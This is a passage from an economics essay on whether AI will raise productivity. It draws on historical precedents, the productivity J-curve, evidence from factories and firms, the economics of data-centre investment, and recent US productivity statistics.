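The evidence for this mostly shows how much AI is used. Scientists account for a larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of employment, and the number of public companies that mentioned AI in connection with research jumped in 2023, to about 60 a quarter. AI-related patents rose by about 50%, but they had reached that level by 2019, before ChatGPT. A patent on AI also doesn't show that AI helped anyone invent something. None of these figures measures whether research produces more for the same effort. The faster progress inside AI companies is better evidence, though it comes from a single field.

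Even if AI meets all the criteria, productivity growth might not rise above its recent rate. Baily and colleagues point out that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, have contributed to recent growth, and their effect may be fading. If these technologies now add 0.5 percentage points a year and that falls to zero, generative AI would have to add 0.5 points just to keep growth unchanged.

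### A few famous successes

Economists study steam, electricity and computers because these technologies changed the world, which makes them a biased sample for predicting what a new technology will do. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to make energy extremely cheap. If it had, it would be a standard example today. To estimate how often promising technologies bring large gains, researchers would need a list of every technology that looked general-purpose early on, including the disappointments. David and Wright's complaint about long lists suggests that it would be hard to agree on one.

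An economist can check whether AI is spreading, improving and prompting inventions without knowing what it will do to GDP. But these criteria came from studying successes, and so few cases can't show how reliably they predict a boom. The detailed histories are more useful because they give evidence about causes as well as outcomes. The factories Devine studied gained because owners rearranged them, and the gains appeared across industries and in two countries. That makes it more plausible that firms must reorganise to benefit fully from AI, though they may not find a better way to organise, and the gain may not be as large.

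The few cases also differ from each other. The table dates steam from Watt's patent and electricity from Edison's first sales of power. The starting point for computers is less obvious.

| | Steam in Britain | Electricity in US factories | Computers in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1769 | 1882 | late 1940s (transistor) or 1971 (microprocessor) |
| Period of largest gains | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | 1995–2004 |
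| Delay | about 80 years | about 40 years | about 50 or 25 years |
| Size of the gain | 0.38 points a year from steam | manufacturing TFP growth rose from under 1% to over 5% a year | 1.8 points a year from IT in 1996–2001, twice as much as before |

The last row mixes three measures, so readers can't use it to rank the technologies. But it shows how much a forecast depends on which precedent the forecaster picks. A gain as large as steam's at its peak would be a quarter of the gain Goldman Sachs forecasts for AI.

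General-purpose technologies don't guarantee fast growth overall. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the era of electrification from 1894 to 1930 and the IT era from 1971. Productivity growth tended to be lower in these eras than in other periods, and it slowed at the start of each. Some economists model such slow starts with the productivity J-curve. A long slow start reduces the average gain over the decades that most forecasts cover.

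### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000, at the height of the computer boom, that computers and the internet were not as important to productivity as inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. Those inventions changed how people travelled, heated their homes and did physical work, while computers mainly changed how they handled information. If AI is the next stage of computing, its effect could be limited in the same way.

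Later events support Gordon on how long the gains lasted. The computer boom ended within about five years of the prediction, whereas David and Wright credit the 1920s surge with starting an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Gordon has since made a bet based on his general pessimism about US productivity.

The evidence on the yearly size of the gains is less favourable to Gordon. In growth accounting, computers make a much larger annual contribution than steam did, so not every great invention of the past did more than computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors than IT, but that IT prices fell much faster than electricity prices. Overall, they emphasise the similarities between the two.

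The objection also depends on AI having the same limits as earlier computers. A spreadsheet could calculate a budget, but a person had to decide what to put in it, check the result and act on it. AI agents can do some of that work, so they may take on tasks that older software never did. But much of the economy involves physical work, where AI depends on progress in robots and other machines.

### Would AI bring its gains sooner?

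Many people argue that AI will face shorter delays because it needs much less new equipment. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring and often wait for a power company to build a line. An office worker today can use AI on an existing laptop, and the equipment AI does need is mostly in data centres that other companies build. This is a good reason to expect faster adoption, and adoption has been fast. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, half of American workers had tried AI at work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power 16 years after one first drove a machine in a factory. These figures are not directly comparable, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user, while the share of factory power measures how much work motors did.

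Much of the delay in productivity gains also came after American factories adopted electric motors. These motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, but most of the productivity gain was still to come. AI may arrive faster because people can use it on laptops they already own, but that doesn't shorten the time it takes to redesign a hospital or an insurance company.

Redesign could still go faster than it did with factories. Owners kept old factory buildings for decades because replacing them was expensive, while a firm can change a software-based process in months, and AI can write much of the software needed. Firms can also copy each other, as British factories did when they electrified faster than American ones. But many firms have to change who makes decisions, who checks the work and who is legally responsible for it, and better software does little to speed that up.

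David and Wright argued in 1999 that history gave good reason to say it was too early to be disappointed by computers, but no reason to predict that a surge in productivity must come or that it would follow the same path as electricity. The same reasoning applies equally to AI. Predicting a date from these precedents is especially hard because the answer depends on the year from which the delay is counted. If the delay began in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), large gains would come around 2042 after a 25-year delay, or around 2057 after a 40-year delay. If it began in the 1950s, when AI research started, a 40-year delay would have ended in the 1990s.

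## Why gains may come late: the productivity J-curve

American factories gained most from electricity only after their owners had redesigned them. Redesign costs money before it brings any return, and official statistics miss much of that spending. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this distorts measured productivity. Measured productivity growth is lower than true growth while firms adapt to a general-purpose technology, and higher later. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

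### How the statistics go wrong

Statisticians count a new machine as output in the year someone builds it and as capital in the years when firms use it. They treat software and research in much the same way. But when a firm spends a year retraining staff or working out which decisions to leave to an algorithm, statisticians usually count the hours as input without counting the new skills and procedures as output.

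Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the new procedures add $300,000 a year to output for ten years.

| Period | Measured output | Uncounted new procedures and skills | True output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | none | $10.0m | $100,000 |
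| Redesign, years 1–2 | $9.0m | $1.0m a year | $10.0m | $90,000 |
| Afterwards, years 3–12 | $10.3m | none | $10.3m | $103,000 |

During the redesign, measured productivity falls 10%, although the firm produces as much as before. It then jumps 14% from its low point. The firm has the same staff and machines throughout, so growth accounting attributes the whole jump to TFP, even though the firm now also uses $2 million of unrecorded capital.

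The redesign in this example was only an ordinary investment, because an extra $300,000 a year for ten years repays the $2 million with about 8% interest. A dip and a strong recovery in the statistics therefore don't prove that a technology has made firms more productive. To make the firm more productive, the redesign must return much more than it cost. If it added $1.5 million a year, about $1.2 million of that would be a true gain.

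For a whole economy, the model gives the error in a single year:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose firms spend 2% of GDP on a technology, and each dollar comes with $9 of hidden investment, which statisticians don't count. If spending grows by 8% a year and the stock of capital by 4%, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.72 percentage points (9 × 2% × (8% − 4%)). If spending growth then slows to 2% while capital still grows by 4%, measured growth is too high by 0.36 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if hidden investment is still large. So hidden investment can explain weak measured growth only while it is growing faster than the capital stock.

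### Estimating hidden investment from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the missing investment from the stock market. Suppose a company owns $9 million of buildings and machines and $1 million of computers, but investors value it at $20 million. If the investors are right, the company must own another $10 million of assets that its books don't record. By comparing many companies, the researchers can see which recorded assets tend to accompany this extra value.

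Among listed US companies between 1961 and 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research spending with $2 to $3. The researchers had no comparable company data for computers and software, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar. They relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4.

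The correction for research was close to zero because research spending has grown steadily for decades. The correction for computers and software was large. In the published paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. Software accounted for about four fifths of the correction in the 2018 draft, and investment in it was still growing fast enough to hold down measured productivity growth. Hardware had reached the later phase, in which measured growth is too high.

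These estimates depend on investors being right. A high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or a bubble, so if investors are too optimistic about AI, this method will overstate firms' productive capital. The estimated value of research capital also varied a lot from year to year.

The correction also doesn't explain the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. In the draft, measured annual TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. Corrected growth fell even more, by 1.68 points, because hidden investment had added more to growth during the computer boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later lowered their totals, but the gap between corrected and official TFP still widened by only about 0.3 points a year after 2004.

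The draft includes a rough calculation for AI. US GDP grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and 0.55% of GDP in 2017 was $107 billion. Companies had recently invested $26 to $39 billion a year in AI, so to account for the gap, they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each of those dollars. That is plausible compared with the figure for computers. But hidden investment that stays at $107 billion a year lowers the level of measured output only once. To reduce growth by 0.55 points every year, it would have to rise by about $107 billion each year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown before 2017, and in their revised summary they describe its effects as "small but growing".

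### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside firms. Working with the US Census Bureau, they used a 2021 survey of about 28,500 factories and a second dataset that follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021. The AI included machine vision for checking quality, software that predicts equipment failures, and AI-enabled robots. About 23% of factories used any AI in 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, so the results don't cover today's generative AI.

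The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. At firms that increased their AI use by this much between 2012 and 2017, TFP fell by about 2% relative to other firms. In the 2021 survey, factories that used more AI had 1.3% lower TFP than otherwise similar ones. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity did not predict AI use, so the lower TFP probably wasn't just a result of struggling factories being more likely to try AI.

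Firms that used more AI in 2017 then grew faster. Over the next four years, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity. That 0.3% productivity gain makes up less than a fifth of a 2% loss, although the two measures are not identical. The growth estimates include only firms that survived until 2021, and McElheran and colleagues warn that the longer-term effects may be less favourable than these estimates.

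McElheran and colleagues also report a much larger loss, a 44% fall in TFP, but this estimate should be read with caution. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared factories whose managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Factories without this barrier used only slightly more AI (0.08 standard deviations) and had about 6% lower labour productivity. If the small difference in AI use caused that whole 6% gap, an increase of a full standard deviation would cut labour productivity by more than half. The 44% for TFP comes from the same kind of calculation, so it could be far off if the two groups differed even slightly in some other way. The researchers apply the estimate only to factories that adopted AI because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

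The effects varied strongly with firm age. The table shows the effects implied by the study's estimates for firms of four ages, again for one standard deviation more AI use.

| Age of firm | Change in TFP, 2012–2017 | Extra labour productivity growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | about 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | about 0 |

By these estimates, young firms gained productivity from the start, while the oldest firms lost productivity and had not recovered it by 2021. Neither pattern is a J-curve, though a 25-year-old firm comes closest, with a loss and the beginning of a recovery. The J-curve in the averages may therefore partly reflect a mix of firms that gained and firms that lost, but four years may also have been too short for older firms to recover.

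The productivity loss associated with AI use also varied with a firm's strategy. It was about 2.5% for a typical firm in this part of the analysis, but only about 1% for firms with a stronger focus on entering new markets. A strategy of low prices and costs made no clear difference.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to real disruption as well as to investment that statisticians fail to count. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older factories also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having front-line workers review performance figures. The researchers estimate that the loss of these practices explains about half of the productivity loss at older factories. These findings come from the same comparison that produced the 44%, so the size of each effect is uncertain. In the invented firm, the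 missing $1 million a year became a useful asset, but a factory that loses output because its new system disrupts a well-run production line may not gain any asset in return.

### Listed companies and organisation capital

The evidence for the rising part of the curve is stronger at large companies. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) studied US public companies and measured their investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills. At companies where this share grew by one standard deviation more, sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, and TFP by an extra 7.5 points, or roughly one point a year (results reported in Long 2026, *Fact of the Week*). Acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends did not explain the difference.

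The researchers trace the gains to organisation capital, the knowledge built into a company's own systems, data and procedures. By their classification, 58% of AI jobs help to build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. According to Babina's online summary, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, the gains built up over several years, came mainly from the AI jobs that help to build organisation capital, and were largest at companies that started with little of it.

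The J-curve model predicts this pattern once firms have made their hidden investments. The pattern also fits the factory results, in which older plants lost procedures they had relied on. Companies with few such procedures lose less and can build more new ones. But the study can't rule out that companies hired AI specialists because they already had good plans for growth. They may also have taken some of the additional sales from rivals.

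The two results don't contradict each other, because one study measures whether factories report using AI and the other counts people who can build it. Babina (2026) warns in a review that datasets on AI invention, use, in-house development and outsourcing can lead to different conclusions. A large company with its own AI team may gain from technology that disrupts a factory that bought it from a supplier. Most of the six years in the study of listed companies came before ChatGPT, so neither result is a good guide to the size of the gains from generative AI.

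### What would count against the argument

The J-curve predicts weak productivity now and strong productivity later, so it can be used to explain away any disappointing result. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, prefer it to other explanations, but concede that the claim that early-stage ideas will eventually transform productivity is "difficult to falsify until they play out over the next few decades". They list three rival explanations: the technology may be less useful than people think, statistics may miss the value of free digital goods, or firms may use technology to take profits from each other. Weak productivity figures today are consistent with all of these, so they are not evidence for the J-curve in particular.

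The theory does make other claims that researchers can check. These findings would count against it:

- Firms that adopt AI make little hidden investment, or that investment has stopped growing quickly.
- Early adopters lose productivity and never make up the loss.
- Firms that reorganise around AI do no better than similar firms that don't.

Most US adopters rent AI from providers, Baslandze and colleagues found. A subscription is an ordinary cost, so it leaves the firm with no hidden asset to profit from later. But even a small AI budget could come with a lot of hidden investment. Suppose a firm invests $300 per employee in AI in a year. If AI is like computers, each of those dollars might come with $9 of hidden investment. That would be $2,700 per employee, or nearly 2% of output at a firm that produces $150,000 per worker. Nobody has a good estimate of this ratio for generative AI, so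 it is hard to say whether hidden investment is large enough to explain the small gains that executives report.

The listed companies' recovery supports the theory, but the evidence from the oldest manufacturers doesn't. Software also gives reason for caution. In the 2018 draft, hidden investment in software began to lower measured TFP noticeably in the 1990s, and the level of measured TFP had still not caught up by 2017. The dip from AI could last even longer, because each new generation of models may lead firms to redesign their work again. Supporters of the theory could make it easier to test by stating in advance when a particular group of adopters should recover.

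There is some direct evidence that reorganising helps. Buteau's blog post *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a randomised trial with 515 start-ups in a three-month training programme. Founders who received guidance on finding more uses for AI and reorganising their work around it won more customers and earned nearly twice as much revenue. Because the guidance covered both, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of reorganising. Start-ups also have few old procedures to replace, and small revenues can double easily. A similar trial with established firms would be a much better test, because those are the firms the theory predicts will struggle at first.

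The delay can also be short. The small Chinese online sellers Barwick and colleagues studied raised their monthly sales by about half after adopting an AI system that dates only from 2024. Because the platform had built the system into their software, they had little to redesign. If more suppliers do this work for their customers, the dip could be shorter and shallower than it was for manufacturers.

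## The investment boom: what it adds to GDP and what it must earn

Spending on data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, is much easier to see than what firms spend on retraining staff and redesigning their work, which official statistics mostly miss. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together expect to spend about $755 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, almost five times as much as in 2022. The fourth premise of the task argument is that AI's gains exceed its costs, and this spending is a large part of those costs. The spending also raises GDP straight away, even if AI never earns it back.

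### How a data centre enters GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre in the US for $10 billion, including $6 billion for servers made abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, the value of what American builders and suppliers produced. The imported servers do not reduce GDP, because subtracting imports only removes foreign production that the investment figure includes.

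Estimates of how much AI adds to growth depend heavily on whether they subtract imports. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. That figure matches a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, which covered all software and information-processing equipment and did not subtract imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted imports in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* and found that technology investment added 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or about a fifth of total growth. According to Fortune (2025), Furman also thought that, without the boom, other sectors might have made up about half of its contribution.

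The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in computers and software contributed a lot to this growth, but Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much, so the direct net effect was close to zero. AI may still have helped indirectly. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that consumption grew quickly because rising share prices, driven by AI, encouraged richer households to spend.

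The boom also competes with other investment. In February 2026 the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics found that business investment in equipment would have been shrinking without AI (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). AI may have been supporting a weak economy or taking money and workers from other projects. Baker favours the second explanation. Investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since early 2025, and businesses in several regions report that they can't find construction workers.

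Building and running data centres can raise output per hour before anyone uses AI to work faster. If a company trains a model and records the cost as research, statisticians count it as investment, so GDP rises even if nobody uses the model. Data centres also employ few people. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US data-centre staff cost roughly $0.4 billion in 2025, compared with $219 billion for the computing. When a consumer or a foreign company buys that computing, output rises with hardly any extra hours of work. In growth accounting, the resulting rise in output per hour appears largely as capital deepening.

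Sales to American businesses don't raise GDP in this way. If a bank pays $1 million for AI and gets nothing useful from it, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount.

### How large the spending is

Wachter and Wachter collected the five companies' figures from their accounts and forecasts. The figure for 2027 is the researchers' own estimate.

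| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, five companies | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

By this measure, the boom in 2026 surpassed the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. But the companies' totals include data centres in other countries and spending unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. The totals also omit data centres that the companies lease from others.

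*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only investment in the US and, for computers, only spending above the pre-boom trend. By this measure, investment in AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. This figure better reflects how much AI investment matters for US GDP than the companies' investment totals, which are more useful for estimating how much they must earn back.

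### AI output and its falling price

Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI the US produces. They start from the electricity that data centres use, work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of more than 140% a year. The amount of computing grew even faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more per dollar.

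They then adjust for quality. For models with a given score on standard tests, the lowest price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models also wrote longer answers, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given result fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much after a year. Users also spent 2.4 times as many dollars, so the output they received grew about 39-fold. The output of research and training, which they assume takes half of all computing, grew about ninefold. The average of the two is a 24-fold increase, or growth of more than 2,000% a year.

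Such growth can have little effect on GDP because the AI industry is still small and its prices are falling fast. It contributed about $250 billion to output in 2025, less than 1% of US GDP. Customers paid only 2.4 times as much for 39 times the output. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but even in fast-moving technology industries they rarely record falls of more than 20 to 30% a year. Businesses also buy much of the output to use in their own work, so it raises GDP only if they produce more with it.

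Test scores are also a poor measure of economic value. A lawyer doesn't become 16 times as productive because last year's model now costs a sixteenth as much. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if every improvement had passed fully into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that official figures miss close to that much today.

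Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. Their quality-adjusted output grew enormously, but their share of GDP stayed small and stable. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually break this pattern. If AI can replace workers, customers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. Prices might then fall more slowly, and growth in AI output would show up in GDP much more directly. That depends on AI removing the weak links that have limited the effect of computers so far.

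### What the spending must earn

An investment pays off if it returns the original cost plus what investors could have earned elsewhere. If a company spends a sum C on equipment that lasts n years, and investors require a return of r, the equipment must bring in each year, after running costs such as electricity,

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15% and a life of four years for AI equipment. The table applies the formula to the $755 billion for 2026, with other lifetimes for comparison.

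| Useful life | Needed each year per $100 spent | Needed each year for 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $62 | $464bn |
| 4 years | $35 | $264bn |
| 6 years | $26 | $200bn |
| 8 years | $22 | $168bn |

Chips can become uneconomic before they break, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Owners can keep old chips useful for longer by moving them to less demanding work. Buildings last much longer than chips, so assuming a four-year life for everything overstates what the investment must earn.

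Between 2024 and 2027, the five companies will have spent about $1.8 trillion more than if they had kept spending at their 2022 level. If what they buy lasts four years, the extra spending must bring in about $640 billion a year. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in about $350 billion in the year to late 2025, and most of that was probably for ordinary computing. AI therefore has to bring in several hundred billion dollars a year more than it did then. Some of this could come from better advertising or lower costs inside the companies.

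The figures for a single set of servers look much better. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Large cloud companies list such a rack for rent at $6.6 to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would pay for itself within a year. If the rack lasts four years, the owner needs only about $1.8 million a year in rent to earn a 15% return, so rents could fall by more than 70% before the return dropped below that. But large customers negotiate lower prices, and the calculation assumes the rack is always rented.

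The short life of AI equipment costs the country as well as investors. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, companies will need about $1.7 trillion of this equipment. If a quarter of it wears out each year, they must spend about $420 billion annually to replace what is lost. GDP includes this spending in full, although it only keeps capacity where it was.

### What managers seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter use the investment plans to work out what managers must believe about AI. They assume companies invest until the last dollar just earns the required return. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a company that wants twice as much capital must believe its productivity has doubled.

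Spending of $155 billion in 2022, with a quarter of the capital wearing out each year, implies an initial stock of $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 the companies spend $2,452 billion, which must replace worn-out equipment and multiply the stock by some factor x:

620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x] = 2,452

This gives x = 2.7, so managers are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. The sector made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the gain adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

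The range of outcomes is much wider, from 5 to 58%, because Wachter and Wachter allow for up to two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. One more jump would bring the total gain to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the investment data directly support only the 5% gain, which is still several times Acemoglu's forecast.

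Wachter and Wachter stress that their method reveals what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Companies may also be racing, each building enough for a market that only a few can win. On the other hand, the model holds output in the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out the gains to firms that get more value from AI than they pay for it.

### Developers' finances and the bubble dispute

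The money to repay this investment must ultimately come from people and firms that use AI. A data-centre owner may recover its costs quickly, but its tenant is often an AI developer that may not recover its own costs. Developers' finances are hard to examine. Carpinelli and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Google and Meta did not report the results of their AI research units separately, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, published no accounts.

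Korinek and McKelvey's estimates allow a rough comparison of revenue and computing costs for the whole US industry. They put revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025, assuming that providers charge 50% more than the computing costs them. The computing to run and train models cost $219 billion, so revenue fell about $55 billion short even before staff costs. The gap would disappear if providers charged twice what the computing costs them, so the result depends heavily on the assumed markup.

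Research cited by Korinek and McKelvey finds that AI companies earn modest but positive margins on running their models. Developers can still face such a shortfall because they also have to pay researchers and train new models. A developer could stop training and keep selling its existing model, but competitors with better models would soon take its customers. A model, like a chip, must therefore earn back its cost quickly.

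A bubble is the part of an asset's price that expected future profits can't justify. Wang and Chen (2026) examine each part of the industry separately in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* They conclude that real revenue supports the largest publicly traded suppliers of chips and computing. Nvidia, for example, took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Wang and Chen find signs of a bubble among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

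The best argument against a general bubble is that demand has exceeded supply. AI data centres have been running close to full capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue grew 82% and its backlog of orders reached $514 billion, according to *FinanceHarness* (2026). In the late 1990s, by contrast, telecommunications companies built fibre-optic networks that later demand did not justify.

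But those orders depend on the customers' finances. Wachter and Wachter estimate Amazon's 2027 spending partly from commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors stopped financing developers that don't yet cover their costs, those developers would rent less computing, the companies that rent it to them would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's revenue would fall too. Chipmakers' strong profits are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because they depend on the spending whose value is in dispute. Borrowing adds to the risk. Alphabet's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, and both Alphabet and Amazon took on much more debt. The evidence fits a useful technology with risky financing better than a pure bubble or a safe investment.

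### When investors lose and users gain

Investors can lose money on a technology that benefits the economy. Suppose an AI service saves a firm $300 worth of work and costs $80 to provide. At a price of $100, the provider earns $20 and the firm gains $200. If competition pushes the price down to $50, the provider loses $30 and the firm gains $250. The total gain is $220 in both cases, so the fourth premise holds for the economy even when it fails for investors.

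Prices below cost can't last, though, and this is a bigger problem for AI than it was for earlier networks because AI chips need replacing within a few years. Fibre-optic cable can carry traffic for decades after the company that laid it goes bankrupt. After an AI crash, the buildings, power connections and trained models would remain, but users would keep the benefit only if they were willing to pay enough for somebody to buy new chips.

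### Power, chips and memory

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030, according to Wang and Chen. The main difficulty is connecting new ones to the grid. *FinanceHarness* cites the agency's estimate that about 20% of planned data centres could be delayed because utilities and their suppliers can't add power lines, transformers and generating capacity fast enough.

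For a company that has already bought its servers, the price of electricity matters much less than a long wait for a power connection. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that power cost $12 billion in 2025, about 5% of the value of US AI computing, so doubling its price would raise the cost of computing by only about 5%. If the company waits a year for a connection, its servers could lose a quarter of a four-year useful life.

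Chips are scarce because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars. Baker notes that US prices for computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Memory is an even clearer bottleneck. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and most of the faster kind that AI chips need. Prices for memory, software and other goods linked to AI have risen enough to raise overall US inflation, according to Carollo and colleagues, so people who never use AI pay part of the cost.

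New power lines and factories can relieve the shortages of grid connections, chips and memory, though building them takes years. The costs of electricity and of regularly replacing chips continue for as long as people use AI. Even a temporary shortage does some permanent harm, because a family that pays more for a computer in 2026 doesn't get the money back when memory becomes cheap again, and no AI company's accounts include that cost.

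## Is AI visible in the productivity statistics?

US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before. Most economists who study the figures accept this. They disagree about whether AI is the cause, because the acceleration began before most firms had heard of ChatGPT and several other things changed at about the same time.

### The record since 2010

The main measure of US productivity is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly figure for output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three quarters of GDP and excludes farms, government, nonprofit organisations and households. According to the August issue of the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019, and by 2.1% a year from then until mid-2026. The extra 0.6 points a year have left it about 4% higher than it would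 be at the old pace. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, so growth has only returned to normal after an unusually slow period.

The size of the pickup depends on which dates an economist compares, mainly because of the pandemic. Output per hour rose sharply in 2020 and then fell back. Syverson attributes most of this swing to changes in who was working. Suppose an economy consists of 100 hours of restaurant work that produce $30 each and 100 hours of office work that produce $90 each, an average of $60. If restaurants cut their hours by half, the average rises to $70, although no one produces more per hour. It falls back to $60 when the restaurants restore those hours.

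Annual productivity growth was 2.1% in 2021, −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. It averaged 2.4% over the last three years but only about 1.5% over all five, no higher than before the pandemic, because the five-year period starts when productivity was temporarily high. Starting the comparison in late 2019 avoids most of this problem.

Other researchers use different periods and data. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, uses industry figures compiled by the Chicago Fed. Bontadini and colleagues compare the years before and after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer.

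| Source | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5% (2007–2019) | 2.1% (late 2019 to mid-2026) | 0.6 points |
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 0.7 points |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 0.8% (2012–2017) | 2.0% (2017–2024) | 1.2 points |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2% (2010–2019) | 2.5% (late 2022 to mid-2025) | 1.3 points |

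All four comparisons show faster productivity growth. Bontadini and colleagues find a large increase partly because they start from an unusually weak period, and Çakır Melek and Miller use different data. The BLS comparison covers the longest periods and Syverson's result is close to it, so the safer estimate of the increase is 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

### Why a single quarter proves little

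In November 2026 the BLS estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that the BLS raised this to 4.9% in December. An annual rate assumes that the quarter's growth continues for a full year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% during the quarter, rather than the 0.9% first estimated, so a small correction to the level caused a large change in the annual rate.

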